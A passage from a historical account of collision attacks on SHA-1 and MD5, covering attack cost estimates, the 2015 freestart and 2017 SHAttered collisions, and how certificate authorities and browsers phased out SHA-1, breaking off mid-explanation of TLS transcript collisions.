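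The last steps were less difficult. Some local collisions are still unfinished at step 80, so the first pair of blocks leaves a small difference between the two states. A second pair uses the same disturbance vector with the signs reversed. When SHA-1 adds the starting values to the final ones, the difference from the second pair cancels the one left by the first, much as in Wang's attack on MD5.

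The estimate of 2^69 comes from counting the conditions a message must satisfy. Message modification satisfies those up to step 22, which leaves 70. A program can test three of these by step 24 and abandon any message that fails, so 67 remain. Producing each message that passes this early test takes about two SHA-1 evaluations' worth of work. One pair of blocks therefore takes 2^67 × 2 = 2^68 evaluations, and two pairs take 2^69. Wang's team could not run the full attack, but they used the method to find a collision in SHA-1 reduced to 58 steps, with about 2^33 evaluations.

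### Four estimates in eight years

Schneier reported the result in *SHA-1 Broken* in February 2005, before the paper was generally available. He could not yet tell whether the attack was real, but he trusted the team and thought SHA-1 was finished for digital signatures.

That August, the cryptographer Adi Shamir presented new work by Wang, Andrew Yao and Frances Yao at the Crypto conference, because Wang had not received her American visa in time. The new attack used a different path and lowered the estimate to 2^63 operations. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1*, noted that Shamir gave few details and that there was no paper. Bellovin (2005), in *faster SHA-1 attacks?*, reported that Shamir considered 2^63 within reach and that people expected the attack to improve further.

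*New Collision Search for SHA-1*, a set of slides by Wang, Yao and Yao, also explained why the obvious next step, satisfying more conditions by message modification instead of leaving them to chance, was difficult. The path already put 50 conditions on the message words after step 16. Since those words all depend on the first 16, the attacker has to use up 50 bits of freedom in the words of steps 12 to 16, which leaves little room for further adjustments. In another set of slides, *Cryptanalysis on SHA-1*, the same three researchers contrasted this with MD5 and SHA-0, where fewer conditions have to hold together in each step.

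In the spring of 2009, other researchers claimed an attack needing only 2^52 operations. Schneier wrote in *Ever Better Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1* that if the analysis was correct, an actual collision should follow within the year. Gutmann (2009), in the mailing list post *SHA-1 collisions now at 2^{52}?*, asked whether criminals with gigabytes of stolen passwords would even notice. No collision followed, and the claim did not hold up. In 2013 the best recognised attack, by Stevens, needed an estimated 2^61 operations, 512 times as many.

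Stevens had improved the method of estimation as well as the attack. Earlier estimates mostly treated local collisions as independent and multiplied their probabilities, but Stéphane Manuel showed that neighbouring local collisions sometimes affect each other. Stevens's program analysed them together and examined every differential path that a disturbance vector allows. It could therefore calculate the exact probability for the later steps and find the conditions that gave the best chance of success.

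The table converts the estimates into time on one core of a 2.3 GHz server processor, a type that Stevens and colleagues used as their yardstick in 2017. Such a core runs SHA-1's compression function about ten million times a second.

| Date | Attack | Estimated cost | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Birthday search | 2^80 | 3.7 billion years |
| February 2005 | Wang, Yin and Yu | 2^69 | 1.8 million years |
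| August 2005 | Wang, Yao and Yao | 2^63 | 28,000 years |
| 2009 | Claim that did not hold up | 2^52 | 14 years |
| 2013 | Stevens | 2^61 | 7,100 years |

### Why no collision appeared for twelve years

The simplest reason the first attack on SHA-1 was announced without a collision is the amount of computation it required. Wang's attack on MD5 needed about 2^37 attempts, so her team could announce it with finished collisions. The SHA-1 attack needed 2^69, about four billion times as much work.

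Researchers instead found collisions for shortened versions of SHA-1. They reached 64 steps in 2006 with a complexity of 2^35, 70 in 2007 with 2^44, 73 in 2010 with 2^50.7, and 75 in 2011 with 2^57.7. They did not reach the full 80 steps until 2017.

Constructing the opening path was another obstacle. Wang's team had followed and adjusted the differences by hand, so little was known about how to do it, as De Cannière and Rechberger (2006) observed in *Finding SHA-1 Characteristics*. They automated the search with a program that starts with almost no restrictions on the bits, narrows them down one at a time, and backs up whenever it reaches a contradiction. An attacker needs such a program because the path for the second pair of blocks has to start from the exact states that the first pair produced, so nobody can prepare it in advance.

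The amount of computation the attack would take was also in doubt. Stevens's method gives the exact probability for the late steps, but not how efficiently a program will get through the early ones. Stevens and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the only way to learn how much it would take was to implement the attack. Jovanovic (2015), in *Collisions w/SHA-1 ~$100,000 TODAY*, gave the range in Stevens's 2012 thesis as 2^60.3 to 2^65.3. The lower figure would have meant a large academic project, and the upper figure is 32 times as high.

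The delay made SHA-1 look safer than it was. Stevens and colleagues cited the lack of a collision as a key reason many companies were reluctant to replace it. Its absence was never good evidence that a collision was far away, because the estimates after 2005 depended on cryptanalysis, while the price of computing fell every year whether or not the cryptanalysis improved.

### The freestart collision of October 2015

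Graphics processors (GPUs) lowered the cost of attacking SHA-1. They have many small cores that perform the same operation on different data, which suits the search for collisions if a programmer can keep the cores synchronized. In June 2015, Karpman, Peyrin and Stevens broke 76 of the 80 steps of the compression function in less than five days on a single $350 graphics card (*Practical Free-Start Collision Attacks on 76-step SHA-1*).

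In October, Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin extended the attack to all 80 steps, as they describe in *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*. The computation took about ten days on 64 GPUs and was equivalent to 2^57.5 SHA-1 evaluations. Renting the machines would have cost about $2,000.

In a freestart collision, the attacker chooses the starting states as well as the message blocks. With f for the compression function, s for a state and x for a block,

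f(s₁, x₁) = f(s₂, x₂)

The two starting states in the example differ in only two of 160 bits. A collision between messages hashed from different starting states is easier to find than a real collision, for two reasons. The attacker can begin in the middle of the computation, fix the values where the conditions are densest, and then calculate backwards to whatever starting states result. The attacker also needs only one pair of blocks, because the difference between the starting states cancels the difference left after step 80.

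Like the attacks of the 1990s on MD5's compression function, this collision was no use to a forger, and no general method turns a freestart collision into a real one. But it proved that a path through all 80 steps worked in practice. It also meant that SHA-1 lost the theoretical guarantee from Merkle and Damgård, as MD5 had in 1993.

The wait for a SHA-1 collision was 16 months, compared with the eight years between Dobbertin's attack on MD5's compression function and Wang's MD5 collisions. Jovanovic had warned against using MD5's history to predict the wait for SHA-1. In 1996 nobody knew how to extend Dobbertin's attack to a real collision, whereas Stevens had already published a method for SHA-1.

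More important for anyone still using SHA-1 was the new cost estimate. Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin now had measurements from a working GPU program, and they calculated that a full collision would take 49 to 78 days on 512 GPUs. At the time, Amazon rented out machines with four comparable GPUs for about $0.50 an hour when it had spare capacity. The price follows directly:

- 49 days × 24 hours × 512 GPUs ÷ 4 × $0.50 ≈ $75,000
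- 78 days × 24 hours × 512 GPUs ÷ 4 × $0.50 ≈ $120,000

They urged browser makers and CAs to abandon SHA-1 sooner than planned, and CAs dropped a proposal to keep issuing SHA-1 certificates for another year.

### SHAttered, February 2017

Stevens and Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, started working on a full collision more than two years before they announced it. The attack, which they named SHAttered, followed Stevens's 2013 method, placing two pairs of near-collision blocks after a shared prefix.

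Ordinary processors in eight Google data centres searched for the first pair. The team split the search into jobs of about an hour each, so that a machine failure or a more urgent task would waste little work. The search took 3,583 core-years. Finding a second solution took another 2,987 core-years and gave the team a little more choice in building the next path. The published total of 6,500 CPU-years includes both searches. After the pair they used, the two states differed in 14 of 160 bits.

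The second pair was much harder to find because it had to cancel exactly the difference left by the first. The first pair could end with any of several equally likely differences, which alone reduced the computation needed to find it by a factor of at least six. The team's first paths for the second pair were also impossible to satisfy. Over the first five steps, only 15 register bits were free, and the message words had to meet 23 equations. Other ways of building the path used up so much freedom that the project seemed at risk. The team eventually wrote the problem as logical constraints and used a SAT solver, a general program for solving them, to find a usable replacement for the first eight steps.

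The search saved work by reusing partial solutions, as Klima's tunnels had done for MD5. The team identified 51 "neutral" message bits, which a program can flip without disturbing the conditions up to a certain step. They also used three "boomerangs", small groups of bits that form a local collision, so that flipping them together delays the side effects longer. From one message that met the early conditions, a GPU could produce many others with very little computation. The GPU tested these up to step 53, and a CPU checked those that passed.

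On a $350 graphics card of the type used in 2015, a prototype found 58,100 partial solutions a second, each with a 1 in 2^48.7 chance of leading to a collision. At that rate, one card would need about 250 years on average. By luck, the team finished after about 40% of the expected work. They used several models of GPU, and the work would have taken 71 years on a single card of the fastest model, 95 on the next and 114 on the slowest. The paper rounds the total to 100 GPU-years, while Stevens and colleagues gave 110 in the announcement on Google's security blog.

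| Part of the computation | Time | SHA-1 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| First pair of blocks | 3,583 core-years | 2^60 |
| Spare first pair | 2,987 core-years | 2^59.75 |
| Second pair of blocks | About 100 GPU-years | 2^62.8 |
| Total | | 2^63.1 |

Google also published the total as 9,223,372,036,854,775,808 computations, which is 2^63 written out. The estimate is less precise than the digits make it look. Stevens and colleagues thought the same attack could have taken anywhere from 2^62.3 to 2^65.1 computations, depending on luck and equipment.

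A birthday search on a 160-bit digest needs 1.25 × 2^80 evaluations on average, or about 1.5 × 10^24. SHAttered took about 2^63.1, or 9.9 × 10^18, which made it about 153,000 times faster. Without the factor of 1.25, the speed-up is 2^16.9, or about 122,000, which still fits the team's statement that the attack was more than 100,000 times faster. On the middle model of GPU, a birthday search would have taken about 18 million years.

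The attack still took far more computation than one on MD5, for which an identical-prefix collision takes about 2^16 evaluations and can be produced on any decent smartphone. The SHA-1 collision took more computation than any earlier public attack in cryptography, about five times as much as the largest earlier record the team compared it with.

### Two PDF files from one collision

SHAttered was an identical-prefix collision, and its two files differ only in 128 random-looking bytes. The team designed the shared prefix so that those bytes would determine which picture a reader sees.

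The shared opening is 192 bytes long, exactly three blocks. It begins as an ordinary PDF file and then starts a JPEG image, with a comment that includes the words "SHA-1 is dead". JPEG software skips comments, and each comment starts with a two-byte length that tells the software how far to skip. The opening ends partway through the header of a second comment, after the first byte of its length. The second byte of the length is the first byte of the collision:

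| | First file | Second file |
|---|---|---|
| Last byte of the shared opening (hexadecimal) | 01 | 01 |
| First byte of the collision (hexadecimal) | 7f | 73 |
| Length of the comment | 383 bytes | 371 bytes |

Each file contains both pictures, and both comment lengths reach past the colliding blocks into the ending that the files share. In the second file, the software resumes reading 12 bytes earlier and reads the header of another comment, which makes it skip the first picture and display the second. In the first file, the software resumes after that header and displays the first picture.

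The pictures come after the collision, so one collision is enough for any number of PDF pairs. The opening refers to entries later in the file for the pictures' width and height, so the forger can set those as needed too. Researchers had built similar pairs for MD5 in 2005, but those relied on features that many PDF viewers lacked. The new pairs worked in all common viewers, and the pictures could be large enough for documents of several pages.

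CWI's *Industry deprecation proved to be too slow* (2017) gives the example of two contracts with different fees but the same SHA-1 hash. The team waited 90 days before releasing a program that would let anyone make such pairs. In the meantime, Gmail and Google Drive started checking PDFs for the technique, and the team put online a free detector based on Stevens's counter-cryptanalysis.

Someone who examines the raw file can find the hidden picture, as with the letters Daum and Lucks forged in 2005. Forging a certificate in another name would require a chosen-prefix collision, which nobody published for SHA-1 until 2020.

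### A forecast from 2012

Four years before SHAttered, Jesse Walker, a cryptographer at Intel, estimated when a SHA-1 collision would become affordable. Schneier (2012), in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?*, published the calculation, which starts from an early figure of 2^60 for Stevens's attack:

1. One SHA-1 evaluation takes about 2^14 processor cycles, so the attack takes 2^74.
2. A server with four eight-core processors provides about 2^61 cycles a year, so the attack takes 2^13, or about 8,200 server-years.
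3. Amazon rents out a server for about $350 a year, so the attack costs about $2.77 million in 2012.
4. Rental prices stay the same while servers double in speed every 18 months, so the cost falls to a quarter every three years.

Walker concluded that organised criminals could afford a collision by 2018 and a university research project could by 2021. Browser makers later relied on this forecast when they set their deadlines for SHA-1 certificates. Hoffman and Schneier's *Attacks on Hashes* (November 2012) described attacks on SHA-1 as already practical "for some attackers".

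Nobody paid the later prices, because Google used its own machines. They are estimates of what the same work would have cost to rent.

| Estimate | Date it applies to | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2012 | $2.77 million |
| Walker | 2015 | $700,000 |
| Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin, using spare capacity | Autumn 2015 | $75,000–$120,000 |
| Stevens and colleagues, second pair of blocks only, using spare capacity | 2017 | $110,000 |
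| Stevens and colleagues, second pair of blocks only, at list price | 2017 | $560,000 |
| Walker | 2018 | $173,000 |
| Walker | 2021 | $43,000 |

Walker's rule gives about $280,000 for 2017, between the two prices for that year. Schneier called the forecast "pretty accurate" in *SHA-1 Collision Found* in March 2017. It was accurate for a calculation of a few lines, but partly by luck, because two errors that readers of the 2012 post had pointed out partly offset each other. One reader, citing measurements of newer processors, put a SHA-1 evaluation at about 2^8 cycles, which would make the attack 64 times cheaper. Another objected that Amazon's $350 server was about ten times less powerful than the one in the calculation. Correcting both errors would lower the 2015 figure from $700,000 to about $110,000.

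That is close to what Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin calculated in 2015, although they based their calculation on GPUs. Walker had noted that his estimate excluded GPUs, and warned that they made abandoning SHA-1 more urgent than his figures suggested. He had set $173,000 as a price organised crime could afford, and by that standard a collision was affordable in autumn 2015, more than two years earlier than he had forecast.

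## How the web stopped accepting SHA-1, 2005 to 2017

NIST set a date for retiring SHA-1 before anyone had an attack on the full function. On 25 August 2004, shortly after Wang's team presented its MD5 collisions, NIST (2004) wrote that nothing published had called SHA-1 into question. It still planned to replace SHA-1 by 2010 with functions that have longer outputs, such as SHA-256, because of "advances in technology". In February 2005, the month Wang's team announced its attack on SHA-1, William Burr of NIST told federal agencies to start planning the change. "There's really no emergency here," he added, according to FCW's *Hashing out encryption* (2005).

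In April 2006, NIST (2006) accepted Wang's attack as practical, although nobody had produced a collision, but kept its deadline of the end of 2010 for agencies to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures. It encouraged them to move quickly to the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256. The main obstacle was that many systems receiving SHA-2 signatures could not yet check them, and NIST thought that some might not be able to for several more years.

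### Three more years

NIST then moved the deadline. Barker and Roginsky (2011), in *Transitions*, set new rules for SHA-1 signatures in January 2011, when the old deadline had just passed:

- through 2010, agencies could sign with SHA-1
- from 2011 to 2013, signing with SHA-1 was "deprecated", which meant that agencies could still do it if they accepted some risk
- after 2013, agencies could no longer sign with SHA-1
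- agencies could go on verifying SHA-1 signatures, with no end date

Their stated reason for the extension concerned RSA keys. NIST had expected 1,024-bit keys to be in serious danger by 2010, but researchers had only just factored a 768-bit number, and some widely used protocols still required 1,024-bit keys. SHA-1 got the same three-year extension because it was in the same strength class, although the attacks on it had improved since NIST chose the date. Barker and Roginsky counted SHA-1 as having 80 bits of strength "for the purpose of discussion", almost five years after NIST had accepted that an attack would take 2^63 operations. They did warn that signing certificates with SHA-1 was very risky and that agencies should avoid it as much as possible.

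NIST also relaxed its position on old signatures. Its March 2006 policy would have limited SHA-1 to three uses after 2010, none involving signatures (NIST, 2022). The 2012 version let agencies verify old signatures.

These rules applied only to federal agencies, and some agencies broke them. Netcraft's *NIST continues using SHA-1 algorithm after banning it* (2014) reported that VeriSign had issued a SHA-1 certificate for NIST's own website on 23 January 2014, three weeks after the ban took effect. The US Navy, several bankruptcy courts and the health insurance site healthcare.gov had also obtained new SHA-1 certificates that month. NIST replaced the one on its main site by 5 February, but its file transfer service was still using SHA-1.

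### Nine years after the attack

The rest of the web had hardly begun to replace SHA-1. In February 2014, Netcraft found that more than 98% of certificates in use had SHA-1 signatures, as did more than 92% of those issued since the start of the year. Most computers could have handled a stronger hash function. Even Windows XP, the oldest system in wide use, had supported SHA-256 since an update in 2008.

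In 2011, the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that writes the basic rules for certificate authorities (CAs), recommended moving away from SHA-1. But its rules let CAs keep using it until browsers that supported SHA-256 were widely used, and they set no date.

In August 2014, Ryan Sleevi, who worked on Chrome at Google, explained the CAs' reluctance on the mailing lists of Chromium, the browser's open-source project. Any CA that refused to issue SHA-1 certificates would lose customers to one that still did, and its refusal would not have protected its remaining customers from forgeries obtained through other CAs.

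### Microsoft sets two dates

Microsoft announced the first firm dates. On 12 November 2013, it told the CAs that Windows trusted to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates for websites and code signing by 1 January 2016 (Microsoft, 2013). Windows would stop accepting SHA-1 website certificates a year later, according to the PKI Consortium's *SHA-1 Deprecation, On to SHA-2* (2013).

Microsoft based this on the record of earlier attacks rather than on a new incident. In *Security Advisory 2880823*, Peteroy (2013) listed the main attacks on MD5, from the 1993 pseudo-collision to the forged CA, next to those on SHA-1, and concluded that SHA-1 was "on a similar trajectory".

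The plan could still change. InfoQ (2013) reported that Microsoft would review it in mid-2015 and consider whether SHA-1 still resisted preimage attacks and whether a significant number of systems were unable to switch. Preimage resistance was a poor test for certificates, because a forger needs only a collision.

Sleevi thought the review had left so much room for changes that CAs were not taking the dates seriously. He cited Google's certificate records. Of the certificates seen in 2012 and 2013, 4.1% used SHA-1 and were valid beyond the start of 2017. With 2014 included, the share was 6.2%. Some of that rise is due to timing, since a three-year certificate sold in 2014 runs into 2017 and one sold in 2012 does not. But the figures do show that CAs were still selling certificates that Windows was due to reject before they expired.

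### Warnings in Chrome

Sleevi wanted to avoid repeating what had happened with MD5. Chrome had not been able to drop MD5 until December 2011, three years after Sotirov and colleagues forged a CA certificate. Even then, the change broke security products that companies and schools had installed on their networks. If CAs kept issuing SHA-1 certificates, valid for up to 39 months, until the end of 2015, a large part of the web could stop working on 1 January 2017.

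Google therefore decided to make SHA-1 certificates unattractive well before it refused them. Chromium Blog's *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* (2014), published on 5 September, announced warnings that would become more severe with each version of Chrome. They depended on when the site's certificate expired:

| Version | Expires January–May 2016 | Expires June–December 2016 | Expires 2017 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
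| Chrome 39, November 2014 | No warning | No warning | Lock with a yellow triangle |
| Chrome 40, after the holidays | No warning | Lock with a yellow triangle | Blank page icon, as on an unencrypted site |
| Chrome 41, 2015 | Lock with a yellow triangle | Lock with a yellow triangle | Lock with a red X, "https" crossed out |

The warnings also appeared if a CA further up the chain had signed with SHA-1. A SHA-1 signature on the root certificate did not trigger them, because browsers recognise trusted roots without relying on their signatures.

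Some CAs had suggested using the issue date instead. Sleevi replied that a browser cannot know when a CA issued a certificate. CAs regularly entered a start date that differed from the issue date, sometimes to help customers whose clocks were slightly wrong and sometimes to avoid checks that browsers applied to newer certificates. Expiry dates are harder to manipulate because an earlier one gives the customer a certificate that is valid for less time.

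Another objection on the Chromium lists was that the warnings served no purpose. A collision attack needs a CA to sign with SHA-1, so it would no longer be possible once CAs stopped doing so in 2016. After that, an attacker would need a second preimage, which nobody expected before the last SHA-1 certificates expired in 2019. But browsers would have gone on accepting any certificate forged before 2016.

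Ben Wilson of the CA DigiCert thought the red X was too severe because nobody had publicly broken SHA-1. Others complained about the short notice. Sleevi answered that Google had discussed its plans with the CAs in February 2014, and that some of them had campaigned for a date of 2020 or later.

The CA Security Council, a group of leading certificate authorities (CAs), used Jesse Walker's 2012 forecast to argue that no practical attack on SHA-1 would appear until 2018. *Why Google is Hurrying the Web to Kill SHA-1* (2014) called this position "absolutely cartoonish". Walker had estimated when organised criminals could afford a collision, but a government could have paid for one earlier. The first public collision came in February 2017, about a year earlier than the CAs had suggested.

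Website owners had a better case. In a comment on *Gradually sunsetting SHA-1* (2014), the Google security blog's copy of the announcement, one administrator described a large group of organisations whose CA sold three-year certificates. Every certificate the group had bought since January 2014 would show the red X in early 2015, although the group had broken none of the CA/Browser Forum's rules. It would have to replace those certificates with shorter-lived ones, then replace them again once its CA had moved to SHA-2.

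Later that month, in Mozilla's *Phasing Out Certificates with SHA-1 based Signature Algorithms* (2014), the maker of Firefox adopted Microsoft's dates.

### The vote to stop issuing

On 16 October 2014, the CA/Browser Forum voted to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016. Kelvin Yiu of Microsoft had proposed the rule, and Kirk Hall of Trend Micro and Sleevi had endorsed it. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 118* (2014), 27 members voted in favour and one, the Japanese CA SECOM Trust Systems, voted against.

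CAs that had been unwilling to give up SHA-1 on their own agreed almost unanimously to do it together. With a common deadline, none of them would lose customers to a rival that still issued SHA-1 certificates. They also had little to gain by refusing, because Microsoft already required every CA on its trusted list to meet the same deadline.

The rule still allowed CAs to keep their SHA-1 root certificates and to use SHA-1 for another year in the certificates that verify revocation messages. From January 2015 CAs were advised not to issue SHA-1 certificates that expired after the start of 2017, but some ignored this. One CA sold the accountancy firm Deloitte a SHA-1 certificate in February 2015 that was valid until 2020. The CA/Browser Forum did not address the last permitted SHA-1 signatures until *Ballot SC-097* (2026).

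### An extension that lasted ten days

Less than three months before the deadline, Symantec asked for another year. On 2 October, *Ballot 152* (Andrews, 2015) proposed letting CAs keep issuing SHA-1 certificates through 2016, provided the certificates expired by the end of that year. Andrews wrote that nearly all customers would be ready in time, but that a very small number of very large companies would not. The three endorsers included Kirk Hall, who had also endorsed the original deadline, and a representative of Microsoft, which had proposed that deadline.

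Coclin (2015), also of Symantec, later wrote that the customers used publicly trusted certificates in large systems unrelated to browsers and needed time to replace hardware and software. They also asked why a new certificate was more dangerous than an existing one with the same expiry date. A new one is more dangerous because a forger can craft the request for it.

Eric Mill objected on different grounds. He argued in *Ballot 152* that large customers already had a clear voice in the forum through their CAs, and that the forum also had to keep its credibility with the public.

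The freestart collision announced that month led Andrews to withdraw the proposal on 12 October, on behalf of Symantec and the endorsers. Netcraft's *One million SSL certificates still using “insecure” SHA-1 algorithm* (2015) attributed the withdrawal to the researchers' lower estimates of what a full collision would cost.

The new estimates stopped an extension within days but had less effect on browsers. Mozilla considered refusing all SHA-1 certificates from July 2016 instead of January 2017, and Microsoft's *SHA-1 Deprecation Update* (2015) mentioned June 2016, but neither company refused them earlier than planned.

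### People with old devices

In December 2015, Facebook and the network company Cloudflare objected that the deadline would cut people off from encrypted websites. When browsers dropped MD5, even very old ones could use SHA-1 instead. But some devices supported no replacement for SHA-1, mainly computers with early versions of Windows XP and Android phones from before 2011.

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, found that 1.69% of browsers in the company's traffic could not use SHA-2. Cloudflare handled more than 2.2 billion visitors a month, and in *SHA-1 Deprecation* Prince calculated that this share was over 37 million people. It was 0.74% in the United States, but 6.08% in China, 5.39% in Cameroon and 5.25% in Yemen. The Register (2015) reported that Facebook's security chief, Alex Stamos, put the worldwide figure at 3% to 7%.

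Mozilla had already run into this problem when it moved its own website to a SHA-2 certificate. Firefox downloads fell because people with old browsers could no longer reach the page that offered a new one.

Facebook and Cloudflare had built a workaround. Their servers checked how a browser opened the connection, then sent a SHA-2 certificate to modern browsers and a SHA-1 certificate to old ones. Alibaba did the same for its shopping sites. To keep doing this after 2015, Facebook and Cloudflare asked the CA/Browser Forum for a new class of "Legacy Verified" certificates. CAs would issue these SHA-1 certificates only to organisations that showed they sent them to old browsers alone. If someone found a way to trick a modern browser into accepting one, and nobody could fix it, the organisations would have to give up the workaround.

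Limiting SHA-1 certificates to a few vetted organisations would have made it harder for a forger to get a crafted request signed. But a forged certificate would still have worked in any browser that accepted SHA-1, which at the end of 2015 included all the major ones. The old devices would have remained exposed even after those browsers stopped accepting it, because they could use nothing else.

Prince also overstated the effect of the deadline when he wrote that most of the encrypted web would be closed to these users after 31 December. PKI Consortium (2016) replied that little would change for them in 2016, because sites could keep their existing SHA-1 certificates. Most of the damage had already happened, since 84.1% of the 200,000 most popular sites had moved to SHA-2 by December 2015.

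The forum did not create the new class. Cloudflare kept using its workaround, and by March 2016 it had sent SHA-1 certificates to old devices more than 500 billion times, according to its *TLS certificate optimization technical details*. Facebook stopped in early November 2016, and a company representative told SecurityWeek that there had been "no measurable impact".

That is hard to reconcile with Stamos's figure of 3% to 7% a year earlier. Many people may have replaced their phones in the meantime, or the first estimate may have been too high. Facebook would surely have noticed if several per cent of its users had lost access in November.

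### Firefox turns SHA-1 back on

Browser makers ran into a different compatibility problem. On 1 January 2016, Firefox 43 began to reject SHA-1 certificates issued after that date. Hardly anyone should have noticed, because CAs had stopped issuing such certificates.

Some antivirus programs and company security scanners sit between the browser and the website to inspect encrypted traffic. They replace each site's certificate with one they generate on the spot. Some signed these replacements with SHA-1, and Firefox rejected them as new SHA-1 certificates. Mozilla's *Man-in-the-Middle Interfering with Increased Security* (2016) describes how people whose traffic passed through these products lost access to every secure website, including those that had moved to SHA-2 long before. SecurityWeek reported that Mozilla turned SHA-1 support back on in the next release while it worked out how many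 people the change had affected.

Chrome's removal of MD5 in 2011 had failed in much the same way, as Google publicly described in 2014. Mozilla still did not know how common these products were. Before its next attempt, in December 2016, Mozilla sent some users an add-on that connected to a Mozilla site and checked whether the expected certificate arrived. It then disabled SHA-1 for a small group of users and gradually expanded the group. Mozilla's *Phasing Out SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2016) also limited the ban to certificates from publicly trusted CAs, so a company's own CA could still use SHA-1 on the company's network.

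### Exceptions for payment processors

Some of the large customers that Symantec had spoken on behalf of in October 2015 missed the deadline. Payment processors such as Worldpay had shop card terminals that could not use SHA-256, and they asked for exceptions after CAs had stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates.

Mozilla set minimum conditions for CAs with customers in this position. A CA had to keep its SHA-1 certificates separate from any system that could issue website certificates. It also had to restrict the intermediate certificate that signed them so that it could not be used to issue website certificates. Otherwise, a forger with a chosen-prefix collision could turn any SHA-1 signature made with a CA's key into a website certificate, even if the CA had signed something else.

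A customer who wanted an exception also had to submit the exact text of each certificate to the CA/Browser Forum before the CA signed it. Outsiders could then look for signs of a collision, and nobody could alter the request afterwards.

Symantec broke this safeguard in July 2016. While preparing one customer's application, it mistakenly signed eight of the certificates instead of only drafting them. Modi (2016) reported the error for Symantec the next day and said the company had revoked all eight. Andrew Ayer, who followed CAs' mistakes closely, replied that revocation did not remove the risk, because a malicious twin of one of the eight could have had a different serial number, which Symantec had not revoked. There was no sign that such a twin existed.

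Symantec had made a similar mistake in January, when it issued five SHA-1 certificates that customers had requested before the deadline, according to Mozilla's list of the company's errors.

### How far the web had moved by February 2017

In September 2014, Google wrote that the web should stop using SHA-1 before anyone publicly demonstrated an attack. To meet that goal, the web had to stop before 23 February 2017, when SHAttered was announced.

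The most useful figures come from SSL Pulse, a regular survey of popular websites, because it measured SHA-256 use at both the start and end of the main period of change. DigiCert's *What is SHA-2 and how it affects you* (2014) cites its finding that only 15% of sites had SHA-256 certificates in September 2014. By December 2015, 84.1% did. Chrome's warnings probably account for much of this increase. DigiCert made SHA-256 the default for new certificates and urged customers to replace their old ones specifically to avoid the warnings. But the ban on issuing SHA-1 certificates was also approaching, so the effects are difficult to separate.

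Heartbleed, an unrelated software bug that researchers announced in April 2014, had earlier helped move websites off SHA-1. The bug may have exposed the private keys of about half a million certificates. Their owners had to replace them quickly, and many CAs were already using SHA-256 for new certificates. According to Netcraft, SHA-2 certificates first outnumbered SHA-1 certificates in May 2015.

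Estimates of how widely SHA-1 was still used in late 2016 differ. AffirmTrust, a CA, found that SHA-1 certificates made up 2.5% of those online in November. Dark Reading's *As deadline looms, 35 percent of web sites still rely on SHA-1* (2016) reported an estimate of 35% of websites for the same month, from the security company Venafi. Venafi's figure for the following March was 21%, according to Information Security Buzz's *Twenty-One Percent Of Websites Are Still Using Insecure SHA-1 Certificates* (2017).

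| Date | What the survey counted | Share with SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | Certificates in use (Netcraft) | More than 98% |
| September 2014 | Popular sites (SSL Pulse) | About 85% |
| May 2015 | Certificates in use (Netcraft) | Just under half |
| December 2015 | The 200,000 most popular sites (SSL Pulse) | About 16% |
| November 2016 | Certificates found online (AffirmTrust) | 2.5% |
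| November 2016 | 11 million websites (Venafi) | 35% |
| March 2017 | Websites (Venafi) | 21% |

Venafi applied its 35% to all 173 million active websites and concluded that 61 million of them relied on SHA-1. That is difficult to believe, because Netcraft had found fewer than a million SHA-1 certificates in October 2015. Each certificate would have had to serve more than 60 sites on average, and many websites had no certificate. Venafi may have included abandoned sites, or certificates that browsers did not trust anyway.

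Measured by traffic, which matters more to users than the number of sites, the web's move away from SHA-1 was almost complete before the first collision appeared. When Mozilla was about to switch SHA-1 off for everyone, it expected the change to affect "well under 0.1%" of web traffic, in a statement that the blog Insufficient Coffee (2017) also carried. Most of the remaining sites had few visitors.

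The browsers finished at different times:

| Browser | Refused SHA-1 certificates from public CAs | Relative to SHAttered |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome 56 | Late January 2017 | About four weeks before |
| Firefox | For a growing share of users from January 2017, for all on 24 February | One day after |
| Edge and Internet Explorer 11 | 9 May 2017 | 75 days after |

Mozilla had announced the schedule for its last step the previous autumn, before the collision, and its *The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2017) cited SHAttered as confirmation of that decision. Microsoft was the last to finish, more than four months after its own deadline, although it had been the first to set a date.

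Google had therefore largely achieved its aim of staying ahead of a public demonstration, but somebody could have found a collision in secret. In autumn 2015, when nearly a million websites still had SHA-1 certificates and every major browser accepted them, estimates put the cost of a collision at about $100,000. To impersonate a website, however, an attacker would have needed a chosen-prefix collision, which is harder to find. Stevens still estimated that this would take about 2^77 SHA-1 computations, some 16,000 times as much work as SHAttered.

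Even in May 2017, Microsoft blocked SHA-1 only for certificates from the public CAs on its list. Edge and Internet Explorer continued to accept SHA-1 certificates that companies had issued for their own networks, though Microsoft (2017) recommended replacing them.

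## Where MD5 and SHA-1 survived, 2016 to 2026

By mid-2017 the major browsers rejected SHA-1 certificates from public certificate authorities (CAs), and they had rejected MD5 certificates for years. Both functions remained in connection protocols, network logins, email encryption and software development. Engineers often kept them because they believed collisions were harmless outside certificates. They were right about some uses, but researchers were still finding the first working attacks on others in 2024.

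### Signing a conversation

TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, begins with a handshake in which two computers agree on keys and algorithms. To check that nobody has altered their messages, they sign or otherwise authenticate a digest of the transcript, the record of everything sent so far. In 2015 many programs still supported MD5 for these signatures.

Defenders of this practice usually argued that a handshake contains nonces, fresh random numbers that an attacker cannot predict. They reasoned that an attacker who cannot choose the whole text in advance would need a second preimage, which is infeasible to find even for MD5. Hoffman and Schneier had reasoned similarly in 2005. Cryptographers who wrote security proofs for TLS, however, routinely assumed that its hash functions resisted collisions. *Transcript Collision Attacks* (Bhargavan and Leurent, 2016) investigated which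 side was right.

Suppose a client sends a message m₁ and a server answers with m₂. An attacker between them passes a different message m₁′ to the server and a different answer m₂′ to the client, such that

hash(m₁ | m₂′) = hash(m₁′ | m₂)

where "|" joins two messages. The client signs the digest on the left, and the server expects a signature on the digest on the right. Because the two are equal, the attacker can simply forward the client's signature.

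The difficulty is that the attacker has to send m₁′ before seeing m₂, which contains the server's nonce. A chosen-prefix collision gets around this:

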